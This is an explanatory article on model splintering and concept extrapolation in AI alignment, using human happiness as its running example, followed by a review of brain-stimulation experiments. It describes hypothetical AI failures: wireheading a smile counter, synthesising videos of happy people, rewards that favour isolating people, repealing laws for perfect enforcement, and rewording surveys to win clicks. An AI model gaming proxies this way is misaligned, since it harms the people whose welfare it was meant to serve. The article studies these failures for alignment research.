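# Model splintering and concept extrapolation applied to human happiness and welfare

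## Happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together

Model splintering occurs when a concept breaks down because features that always occurred together in one model of the world no longer occur together in another. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term in 2020. He has since worked with Rebecca Gorman and other colleagues on the remedy, concept extrapolation, which extends a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Both ideas belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Human happiness is a recurring example in this field.

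In an example from Armstrong, someone wants a very capable system to preserve a world with happy people in it, and trains it on videos of happy people. The system might learn that its goal is to make people happy, or that its goal is to make more videos of happy people. The second goal fits the training better, if anything, because the system only ever received videos. While the system is weak, both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, since the easiest way to get such a video is to find a happy person and film them. A system that can synthesise footage could produce endless videos of happy people while actual people fared badly. Armstrong proposes that the system recognise both goals and pursue a mixture of them.

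### Basic terms

A *feature* is any property that a model uses to describe a situation, such as whether a person is smiling, whether they are laughing, or whether the sun is out. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples came from. If every training video shows a wedding or a beach holiday, a hospital ward is outside that range ("out of distribution"), and what the system learned about happiness may not hold there. A *reward function* assigns each situation a score, which the system works to maximise. In the simplest version, a happy person scores 1 and an unhappy person scores 0.

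Happiness can't be measured directly, so in practice the score comes from a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people really want, such as smiles. Proxies are subject to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it as a means of control. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), explains that selecting for a high proxy selects both for the true goal and for the gap between the proxy and the goal. For example, if a hotel chain pays its staff bonuses for smiling, some of them will be contented, but much of the smiling will be practised.

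*Wireheading* means obtaining reward by taking over the signal that measures success, without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. A system that earns a point for each smile its camera detects could put a photograph in front of the lens or overwrite the count. Franklin and colleagues note that the measuring device is usually much smaller than the thing it measures, so the system has less to take over.

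In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because that goal also fitted its training. This can happen even when the signal stays intact. The primer's example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns the reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end. A companion robot could go wrong about happiness in the same way. If the contented residents of a care home always sat in the garden during training, the robot may learn to take people to the garden, and competently keep doing so in January, when it is too cold for them to enjoy it.

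### What the word covers

Armstrong holds that "happiness" is a label for a collection of correlated features rather than a fundamental concept. These features include a feeling of joy or contentment, smiling, brain chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, the answer "I am happy" in a survey, and the success or safety that tends to cause the feeling. Nobody thinks to list some of the others, such as being a living creature with a continuous experience and identity, because everything we have called happy so far has had them. He compares the label to the g factor in intelligence research, which psychologists define by the correlation between abilities at different mental tasks.

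The features of happiness do not always occur together. People whose facial muscles are frozen cannot smile, but they can certainly be happy. People with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, may feel content from moment to moment but lack the continuity that usually goes with contentment. Armstrong considers their case a judgement call, and his instinct is to widen the definition of happiness to include them. A program that prints "I am happy" forever produces the verbal report but has none of the other features. Armstrong prefers to coin a separate term for this, such as "simple algorithmic happiness", rather than stretch the word "happiness" to cover it.

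The examples from which a system learns about happiness do not show that the feeling is the part that counts, even if happiness is just the feeling and smiles and surveys are only evidence of it. The amnesia case also suggests that the feeling itself has separable parts. Armstrong accepts a good part of the view that happiness is the feeling. People clearly value happiness as an inner state, so a system that finds smiles and feelings diverging should follow the feelings. Franklin and colleagues make the broader claim that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. A chemist might well dispute this for gold, but the argument about happiness requires only that ordinary examples fail to isolate a core.

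Philosophers disagree about what the core would be. Some say a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Others say it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or is satisfied with their life as a whole. Still others list goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These theories conflict over unusual lives, such as that of a man who takes great pleasure in a marriage that is a sham, but they lead to the same conclusion about most lives. A woman with good friends, decent health and work she chose will usually feel well, have much of what she wants and say that her life is going well. Because a thousand examples like her would fit all of the theories, a system that learned "welfare" from them would have no evidence about which theory to follow.

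### When the label is also a goal

Splitting a word into narrower terms does little harm as long as the word is used only to describe. The best way to split it depends on the purpose. Nationality, for example, is a key concept for a historian but of little use to a geneticist, and the reverse is true of eye colour. A psychologist who decides that people with amnesia have something other than "true happiness" is proposing a finer vocabulary, which colleagues can accept or reject.

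Happiness is also a prescriptive label that marks what to pursue, so the same decision affects the patients. If a system is meant to increase happiness but its definition excludes people with amnesia, it will not work for their contentment and may sacrifice it to any other goal it has. Too broad a definition is also a problem. If the printing program counts as happy, running a billion copies of it is a far easier way to raise the total than improving one human life.

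*Value generalisation 2* (Armstrong, 2026) points out that observation does not settle where a prescriptive label should go. Researchers can test a descriptive concept by its predictions, which is how they refined the concept of heat and discarded the vital force. Values have no such ground truth. A system instructed to prevent human suffering also may not drop the concept of suffering just because a description in terms of atoms predicts the world better. It must keep some concept in that role, however it comes to describe the world. The problem is general, because goals such as "increase human happiness" or "save lives" refer to features of a model and not directly to the underlying physical reality (Armstrong, 2026, *Value generalisation theory of change*). When the model changes, the goal can lose its definition even if its wording stays the same.

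### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The argument about happiness as a goal for machines predates the term "splintering". In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison rejected rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he considered them inevitably ambiguous. He wanted designers to give intelligent machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, warning that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

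Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, quoted the proposal in a draft book chapter and asked whether such a machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) protested that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that such pictures would not fool it. He added that he had moved on from hard-wiring, having proposed in 2004 two learning processes that never stop. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when those humans agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for human happiness as currently recognised.

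Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any machine can tell a molecular smiley-face from a human smile, because the two images differ. Whether both count as "smile" is a further question, and the training examples leave it open. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, supports this with some arithmetic:

- A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images.
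- A concept sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of the number of images.
- Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that remain, so singling out one concept by examples alone would take 2^65,536 of them.

No one can supply that many examples, so how a system generalises from the ones it gets depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. This bias may not match what its designers intended. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story whose source he could not trace. In the story, researchers for the US Army trained a neural network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks, and it classified another 100 without error. It then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of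 empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

Some cases are not covered by any examples people could have labelled beforehand. Yudkowsky argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it would be murder to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the moral considerations her case raises would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. He also objects that even a machine that learned the concept "smile" perfectly could, once powerful enough, wire human faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's defence, better recognition, does not help here, because the smiles would be real and the fault would lie in using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

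Hibbard accepted the distinction between discriminating and classifying when Yudkowsky first drew it, in June 2006. In a later message under the same subject line, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley-face is not a human, and that they constantly rely on such agreement to know what others mean. He argued that a machine rewarded for classifying as people do would learn to do the same. Yudkowsky replied in the 2008 essay that a machine rewarded for human agreement could mass-produce easily made objects that fit its concept of people agreeing.

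Results in machine learning have since supported Hibbard on recognition. When a reader of the essay put the smiley-face case to a language model in the 2020s, the model got it right. Yudkowsky had also mocked the idea of training a neural network on won and lost chess games, and strong chess programs now use neural networks. The inductive bias of large networks is evidently much closer to human habits than a count of possible concepts would suggest. Yudkowsky's defenders say he always meant that a machine could know what people value and still pursue something else. The essay only partly supports them, because it describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good". Hibbard's appeal to consensus also has a gap, because people agree about molecular smiley-faces but are divided over life support and would probably be divided over amnesia. A goal of promoting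 happiness most needs guidance in cases like these last two.

### From splintering to value generalisation

Armstrong's 2020 posts shifted attention from the search for a perfect definition of human values to the transition from one imperfect model to the next, because people seem to manage their own values that way. They begin with firm rules of thumb and work out an extension when they meet a situation the rules do not cover. When the transition leaves a goal or reward function ambiguous, Armstrong calls this *value splintering* or *reward splintering*. Concept extrapolation is called *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value or a goal. These terms overlap heavily with "underspecification", which machine-learning researchers use when many different predictors fit the same data equally well, but Armstrong's version puts more weight on changes in the features themselves, including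 features the system did not have when it learned its goal.

Gorman was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong, according to Fortune (2023), and the two later founded a company, Aligned AI, based on this work. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry describes it as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and dates its launch to February 2022. One reader of Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) complained that people had disagreed for years about whether the approach works, and that the announcement did not explain what was different this time.

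The 2023 primer by Franklin and colleagues introduces splintering through the changing definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medical advances broke this correlation, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The usual definition is now brain death, which would have to change again if doctors learned to reconstruct brains. Happiness is a harder case because the amnesia example has no obvious answer, whereas nobody seriously doubted that a transplant patient who walked out of the hospital was alive.

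In his 2026 posts, Armstrong calls the skill *value generalisation*, meaning an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor people have seen before. He now counts Goodhart problems, wireheading and most other standard alignment failures as failures of this skill. In 2020 he had advised some caution about such a broad category, because a framework that seems to fit everything may not be solving anything.

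## How a learned concept of happiness splits in new conditions

Armstrong's formal account of splintering is meant to cover any model of the world, from the physics of gases to a shopkeeper's idea of a satisfied customer. He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}:

- F is the set of features. For a gas, these are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. For a person, they might be smiling, feeling content and having friends.
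- E is the set of environments in which the model holds at least roughly. The ideal gas law, for example, works at ordinary temperatures and pressures and fails at extreme ones.
- Q is a probability distribution that connects the features. It gives the chance of some facts given others, such as the chance that someone is content given that they are smiling.

A second model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, is a *refinement* of the first if it covers every situation the first one covered and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Formally, a map q must take each environment in the new model to one in the old model, and every old environment must have at least one new environment mapped to it. Several new environments may map to the same old one. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume that the molecules occupy. Here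 q maps a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, both at standard temperature and pressure, to the same old environment, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure".

Suppose the old model has a reward function R. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R′ on the new model that gives the same scores wherever the models overlap, so that R′(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that corresponds to an old environment q(e). R′ can give any score to the other new environments. For example, if a system learned to score happiness at weddings, a refactoring must give the wedding guests their old scores, but it may give a hospital patient any score.

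### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong tries out these definitions on an example he borrows from Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow and contain palladium. A supervisor who pays attention only to colour labels some objects, and a machine learns from the labels. The machine also notices shape, texture and glow, so it could take the label "rube" to mean red, cubic, smooth or dark. It could also use any weighted sum of the four features, as long as the weights add up to 1. Some of the weights can even be negative, as in this example:

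R = cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red

An ordinary rube scores 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, and an ordinary blegg scores 0. These are the scores the supervisor wanted, even though the machine penalises the one feature the supervisor cared about. The mistake does no harm as long as the features occur together. If the machine can see only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer the other three features and will still count the object as a rube.

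Suppose that everyone in the training examples who feels content also smiles, reports being happy and has friends, and that everyone else lacks all four features. The reward "contentment + ½ smile + ½ report − friends" then gives every contented person 1 and everyone else 0. If people can be content without friends in new conditions, a contented person who smiles and reports being happy scores 2 without friends and only 1 with them. A system that maximised this reward would have a reason to isolate people, and nobody could detect this from its training scores.

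Features that never vary in training cause a related problem. A system that learns to distinguish happy humans from sad ones gives no weight to being human, because both groups are human. Armstrong points out that it might end up replacing people with humanoid robots.

New features do not always splinter the reward. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, all the rules can still agree on every object in the factory. But if someone finds a furred red cube, the colour rule counts it as a rube and the texture rule does not. That one object splinters the reward, even if the factory also holds a billion ordinary rubes and a trillion ordinary bleggs.

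Taken strictly, this definition would make almost any change a splintering. Suppose the extra object is an ordinary rube. One refactoring counts all red objects and another counts all except that one, yet both match the old labels. The same problem arises if the factory merely stays open for a few more seconds. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*, which roughly match the old reward in the old situations and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. A reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings that clearly disagree. He admits that this definition depends heavily on words like "simple" and "roughly", and treats splintering as a matter of degree, for which he has proposed a formula. Simplicity also depends on the features available. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be awkward in terms of the difference from standard temperature.

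Extending a goal in small steps can hide an ambiguity. Suppose a machine learns to count red objects in a training room where every red object is a cube. It represents only colour when it leaves the room, and learns about shape later. "Count red objects" then has one natural extension at each step. If the machine compares the training room directly with the wider world, using both features, it finds two natural extensions. Armstrong concludes that a system should look for splintering by going back to its original training situation rather than to its latest version of the goal. A system that has spent years raising survey scores should thus return to its first examples of happy people when it learns something new about them.

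### A customer survey

Armstrong's main example for happiness is a system that deals with customers one at a time. After each exchange, the customer clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". In the training data, the reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so at this stage the reward always matches the click.

The system then adds a feature for whether the customer arrived in a good mood. Customers in a good mood presumably click "happy" more often, so the system gets better at predicting clicks. It still has no evidence that the reward is for anything other than the click.

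Next the system adds a feature for smiling. In its existing records, smiles match the reward almost perfectly, so the reward could be for the click, the smile or some mixture of the two. Armstrong says that the rewarded feature has splintered at this point but the reward has not. In the data the system already has, maximising either feature also maximises the other, so the ambiguity doesn't affect what it should do.

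The reward itself splinters when the system encounters customers whose smiles and survey clicks do not match. One customer smiles but leaves before answering the survey, while another is bored and clicks "happy" at random.

| Customer | Score if the click counts | Score if the smile counts |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles and clicks "happy" | 1 | 1 |
| Does not smile and clicks "disappointed" | 0 | 0 |
| Smiles and leaves before the survey | 0 | 1 |
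| Is bored and clicks "happy" at random | 1 | 0 |

The click fits the training data exactly, and the smile fits it with a little noise. But Armstrong considers smiling a much more reliable sign of happiness than filling out a survey, so a system that always kept the best fit would choose the worse reading here. Both readings could also be wrong, for example if a customer smiles, clicks "happy" and leaves with a loan he cannot afford. A system can account for whether the exchange was good for him only if its model has some feature that reflects this.

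### Conflicts between goods and changes the system causes

Splintering can also occur when two features never conflicted in training. Armstrong imagines a system that is both a police officer and a social worker, with the goals of enforcing the law and making people happy. Some of its training cases involve a happiness survey but no law to enforce, and others involve a law but no survey. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it achieves the goal that applies. If it then has to deal with an unlicensed street musician whose audience is delighted, its training gives it no way to weigh one goal against the other. Similarly, examples showing that comfort and independence are both good for welfare do not settle whether an elderly man should move to a care home where he would be more comfortable but less independent.

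Learning more can sometimes remove an ambiguity. The police system might develop a feature for human approval and learn that people approve of both happy citizens and law enforcement. It could then use approval to score cases where the two conflict. This helps only if approval splinters less than the features it replaces. Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that a powerful machine could manufacture agreement, applies here too.

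The system's own actions can also break a correlation. During training, any changes to the law come from outside the police system. A more powerful system might be able to get most laws repealed and so achieve perfect enforcement. Armstrong wants systems to be especially cautious about such splits. The survey system could turn away gloomy customers, reword the buttons or even change what people mean by "happy". It has an incentive to do so whenever getting a click is easier than satisfying a customer.

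### Honour, gender and happiness

Armstrong compares happiness with honour and gender by imagining AI systems built in the past. Homer might have programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. A Victorian might have programmed one to protect women. A modern programmer might tell a superintelligence to increase human happiness. In his view, honour has already splintered, gender is splintering now, and happiness probably will splinter in future.

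Honour has meant reputation, personal integrity, noble rank, chastity and vengeance, among other things. Armstrong thinks most people in an honour culture would still have felt strongly that it was one well-defined thing. Few people today would expect someone to be honest because of their high rank, so an instruction to increase honour would give a system several different goals.

The features associated with gender have become less informative over time. In middle-class England before 1870, someone who wore dresses in public almost certainly could not vote, could not own property if married, and would be expected to run the household. By the 1960s, people in Britain could still roughly define two genders, but they could infer much less from a person's gender. A Victorian AI that treated all these features as part of being a woman might have tried to protect women by keeping them out of paid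 work.

Political change can also cause splits. In the talk slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person had a clear identity until the events of the 1990s brought its parts into conflict.

Philosophers have long distinguished true happiness from drunken or drugged pleasure. Armstrong takes this as evidence that happiness had already splintered a little, since people who had never experienced the difference would have found the distinction baffling. But many of its features still usually occur together. He suggests two ways in which future technology might separate them:

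- Someone might create a kind of human who wants to be left alone but is lonely and unhappy in solitude. Giving these people what they want would make them feel worse.
- A brain, or part of one, might loop forever through the feelings "I am happy" and "I want this moment to repeat forever". It would have both pleasure and a satisfied desire, but little that resembles a life.

In the first case, the view that welfare is pleasure conflicts with the view that welfare is getting what one wants. In the second case, the looping brain seems well off on both views, so anyone who thinks it is badly off must be relying on some other feature, such as continuity or friendship.

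Armstrong asks how Homer could best have extended his own preferences as the features of honour stopped occurring together. Telling Homer to use modern concepts instead of his own would not help much, because ours will splinter too.

### One heir, several or none

Some concepts have an obvious successor when the model changes. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which carried over clearly from Newton's theory to relativity. Temperature has at least two successors: the physicist's quantity, defined by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Air and fire, as ancient Greek physics understood them, have no real successor in modern physics, even though its prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds.

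Armstrong's explanation is that physical reality turned out to be surprisingly simple. Older ideas such as Newtonian energy approximated more exact ones, so they could be extended to those. He adds that physics may look tidier than it was, because physicists may have discarded other possible successors. He argues that human values are not fragments of a single well-defined function, so there is less reason to expect them to have a unique extension.

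Concepts can still extend well to new conditions. Armstrong traces a fairly straight line from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote it did not intend that. He also describes equality before the law as a successful distillation of many conflicting human feelings about fairness. A society that started again from the same feelings might arrive at a different principle. Human rights have been relatively easy to extend partly because it is fairly clear who counts as human. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, people would have had to decide which rights applied to them.

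On this account, happiness is more like temperature than energy. A scientist might extend the concept to new conditions as a measurable state of the brain, while someone else might extend it as a person's own judgement of their life. Armstrong thinks that hard cases such as amnesia have no answer to discover, so we will have to choose which features to attach to the word, but he thinks some choices are better than others. Neither a statue of a happy person nor a story about one should count as happy. He is also confident that something need not be made of carbon to be happy.

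These two claims are compatible if people's reasons for valuing happiness rule out some extensions and leave others open. People value happiness as something that someone experiences, which excludes statues but does not settle how much memory the person needs. A philosopher who believes that welfare simply is pleasure would reject Armstrong's first claim, holding that happiness has one correct extension and that the only difficulty is finding it.

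### Splintering and unfamiliar situations

Machine-learning researchers already study what happens when a system leaves its training distribution, and Armstrong's slides describe this as the current machine-learning version of the splintering problem. One reader of his original account thought the connection was weak. The reader gave the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, which learns to go by colour and so fails on a white cat. The classifier is clearly out of distribution, but its features and probabilities have not changed. The reader suggested that a system can leave its training distribution because its inputs change, whereas splintering results from the system's own learning. The reader also said that in most deep neural networks the set of features never changes and learning alters only the probabilities.

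Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem might work for the other. The reader replied that prevention would differ, because engineers could avoid the first by keeping a system in familiar surroundings and the second by redesigning how it learns. Once either problem had occurred, the response might be much the same, such as switching the system off.

The formalism can include the reader's example, because a larger set of environments with the same features is one kind of refinement. But splintering is not the same as being outside the training distribution. A car painted a new colour may be outside the distribution, yet the concept "car" has only one sensible extension to it. A system could also learn from a medical textbook that some people cannot smile, and discover that its happiness goal is ambiguous before it meets such a person. Splintering can therefore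 serve as a warning while the system's surroundings are still familiar.

The reader also recommended preventing splintering by defining a reward only in terms of sensor readings or commands to the system's motors, which remain in the model however much else changes. For happiness, this would mean rewarding a system for the reading on a smile detector. That goal would stay clear, but it would be the wrong goal.

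Underspecification can arise without any change in the features. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) reports that testing models on held-out data often does not guarantee well-defined behaviour afterwards, and that this behaviour can differ even between training runs. Two companion robots trained on the same videos could therefore pass the same tests and then behave quite differently with a patient who cannot smile.

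Armstrong himself has doubts about the formalism. He told AXRP that it may be too general, that universal frameworks are easy to come by in mathematics, and that he did not know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking. It can easily produce toy examples in which extending a concept works and others in which it fails, so the formalism alone cannot show whether extending the concept of happiness would work. An account of splintering most needs the parts of the theory that cover features and transitions between models, but his slides acknowledge that features do not fit well into category theory, the branch of mathematics he used, and that the transitions are still not easy to understand.

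### Gerrymandered readings

Filan's main objection concerns the rules that natural refactorings are supposed to exclude. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps getting longer, so the world is constantly entering a new state. The examples seen so far fit both "make people happy" and "make people happy until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then make them miserable". The same is true of any learned goal, so if both readings count, every goal is always splintering.

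Armstrong agrees that splintering happens constantly in this sense and that the number of possible extensions is huge, but he thinks far fewer are acceptable. His first reason is that some extensions depend on irrelevant features, such as the length of a blockchain, which almost nobody cares about for its own sake. If someone's values were going to reverse at a certain point, their behaviour would probably hint at it. Filan replies that a new feature might be as unimportant as another block or as important as everyone losing consciousness. People can tell the difference, but only by using the judgement that the system is supposed to acquire.

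Simplicity also counts against a rule that reverses for no reason, although Armstrong did not want to rely on it too heavily. One of his readers had pointed out that the factory manager might keep one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave them alone, even though "sort every rube except that one" looks like an arbitrary exception. Similarly, a system that tries to cheer people up should leave a widow alone at her husband's funeral. This exception also looks arbitrary if the system represents only moods and smiles, but it becomes natural once the system has a feature for bereavement.

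Armstrong also suggested that strange readings would cancel out when averaged. Suppose happiness is worth 1 today. If one reading makes it worth 0 tomorrow and another makes it worth 2, they average to 1 and the goal is unchanged. Filan objected that averaging the normal reading with its exact opposite gives zero, so the system would place no value on happiness. Both calculations are correct, because the result depends on which readings are averaged and how much weight each gets. For example, a reading worth −1 needs an equally weighted reading worth 3 to bring the average back to 1. Cancellation therefore works only if the system starts with sensible weights.

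Armstrong would set those weights using simplicity and *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about what their own preferences should be. If asked, most people would say they do not want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows. Programmers could also add a rule against unexplained reversals. He compares the difficulty to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

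This is a reasonable answer to the blockchain example. Any system that can predict tomorrow's weather must already favour ordinary patterns over ones that reverse on an arbitrary date, and the same bias would help with goals. The answer is much weaker when people disagree about whether a new feature matters. Suppose it became possible to copy a person's brain onto a computer, and the copy reported being happy. Armstrong would not treat the copy's lack of carbon as a reason to discount its happiness. Someone who believes that only living brains can feel anything would think the copy's reports were worthless. "People who feel content" and "living people who feel content" are both simple descriptions that fit every happy person so far, and people's meta-preferences would probably differ on which one to use.

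## Pleasure separated from the rest of welfare by brain stimulation and drugs

Doctors, experimenters and drug users have already separated some features of happiness that usually occur together. Electrodes and drugs act on the brain directly, so they can produce pleasure or desire without the friends, safety or success that normally go with it. Armstrong recommends that a system follow people's feelings when their feelings and their smiles diverge. The evidence from electrodes and drugs complicates this advice, because enjoying something and feeling driven to get it can also be separated.

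### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The first evidence came from a rat at McGill University. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the psychologist James Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received a pulse of current through an electrode in its brain. He and his colleague Peter Milner then built an apparatus that let rats switch on the current themselves.

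In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) gave rats a lever to press. For three hours each press sent a brief current to the brain, and for the next 30 minutes pressing did nothing. They recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods. At some other sites the rats did all they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes them as saying that the septal reward may have controlled behaviour more powerfully than any reward used in earlier animal experiments.

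Olds (1958) measured the strength of this drive in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Without any reward, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode it pressed at least 200 times an hour, and at the most effective sites up to 7,000 times. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats would cross a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet to reach the pedal, and they endured more pain for the stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured for food. *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats also prefer this kind of stimulation to food and water.

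The results depended on where the electrode was. A rat with a septal electrode pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Olds thought such animals stopped because they had had enough, whereas those with hypothalamic electrodes kept going until they were exhausted.

To check whether the rats were merely acting compulsively in a small box, Olds tested them in a maze. They learned to run to the pedal, and they ran faster on the first attempt of each new day, before they had received any current. This showed that they were seeking the stimulation. Olds thought it also supported the old idea that animals pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain. But he had measured presses, running times and tolerance of pain, which don't directly show how a rat feels.

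### Patients with electrodes

People can describe what brain stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients, many of them from the back wards of state mental hospitals. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. During septal stimulation he reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. In one three-hour session he stimulated himself about 1,500 times, and he protested vigorously when the experimenters disconnected him.

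The experiment's purpose was unethical because Heath was using a suicidal gay patient's pleasure to try to make him heterosexual, and being gay is not an illness. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that the experimenters showed him a pornographic film and later hired a 21-year-old sex worker. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, Heath claimed that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. That claim comes from the man who devised the treatment, and the affair would be weak evidence about B-19's welfare even if it happened.

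Other surgeons who stimulated the septal area to relieve pain got less dramatic results, so B-19's euphoria was not the standard response. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes six patients treated in 1967, only one of whom got satisfactory relief, and a later group in which 12 of 19 got partial relief. Stronger current gave patients in the later group a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Another surgeon's patients reported flushing and nausea.

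*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She controlled the stimulation herself and found that it also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she kept the current at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power, though the bursts never brought her to orgasm.

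*Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the paper's account of what followed. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. The stimulation sometimes set off a racing heartbeat. She begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. Over the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

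The third well-known patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had a deep brain stimulator, an implanted device that sends electrical pulses to a chosen region, in this case the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, adjusted the device after a battery change and asked the man to rate his feelings at each setting on a scale of 1 to 10. He discussed the case with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in a 2012 article on how happy is too happy. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* gives these results:

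| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, at which both feelings were roughly normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that people need room for their moods to vary. The man accepted this but soon stopped coming to check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him. The 2012 article found nothing wrong in principle with raising someone's happiness this way, but objected to the lack of evidence of benefit, the risk of harm and the cost.

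These ratings are a small example of splintering in one man's feelings. Between 1 and 4 volts his anxiety fell as his happiness rose, so a system with data from only those settings could not have determined whether its goal was to make him happy or to calm him. At 5 volts the two goals conflicted, because he still felt fantastic but his anxiety had returned.

Brain stimulation can also make a patient happy without relieving the illness it is meant to treat. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose compulsions had not diminished after surgery. At one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked to keep that setting. Denys replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

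*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a man with Parkinson's disease who became ecstatic within moments of a change to his stimulator's setting. His score on a scale of negative mood fell from 51 to −4. By that scale alone, the new setting was a large improvement, but he also paced about, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score rose back to 46 when the doctors restored the original setting.

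Doctors sometimes watch for a smile or a burst of mirth when they adjust a deep brain stimulator, because it might indicate a setting that will relieve the patient's illness. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that nobody yet knows how well these reactions predict the outcome.

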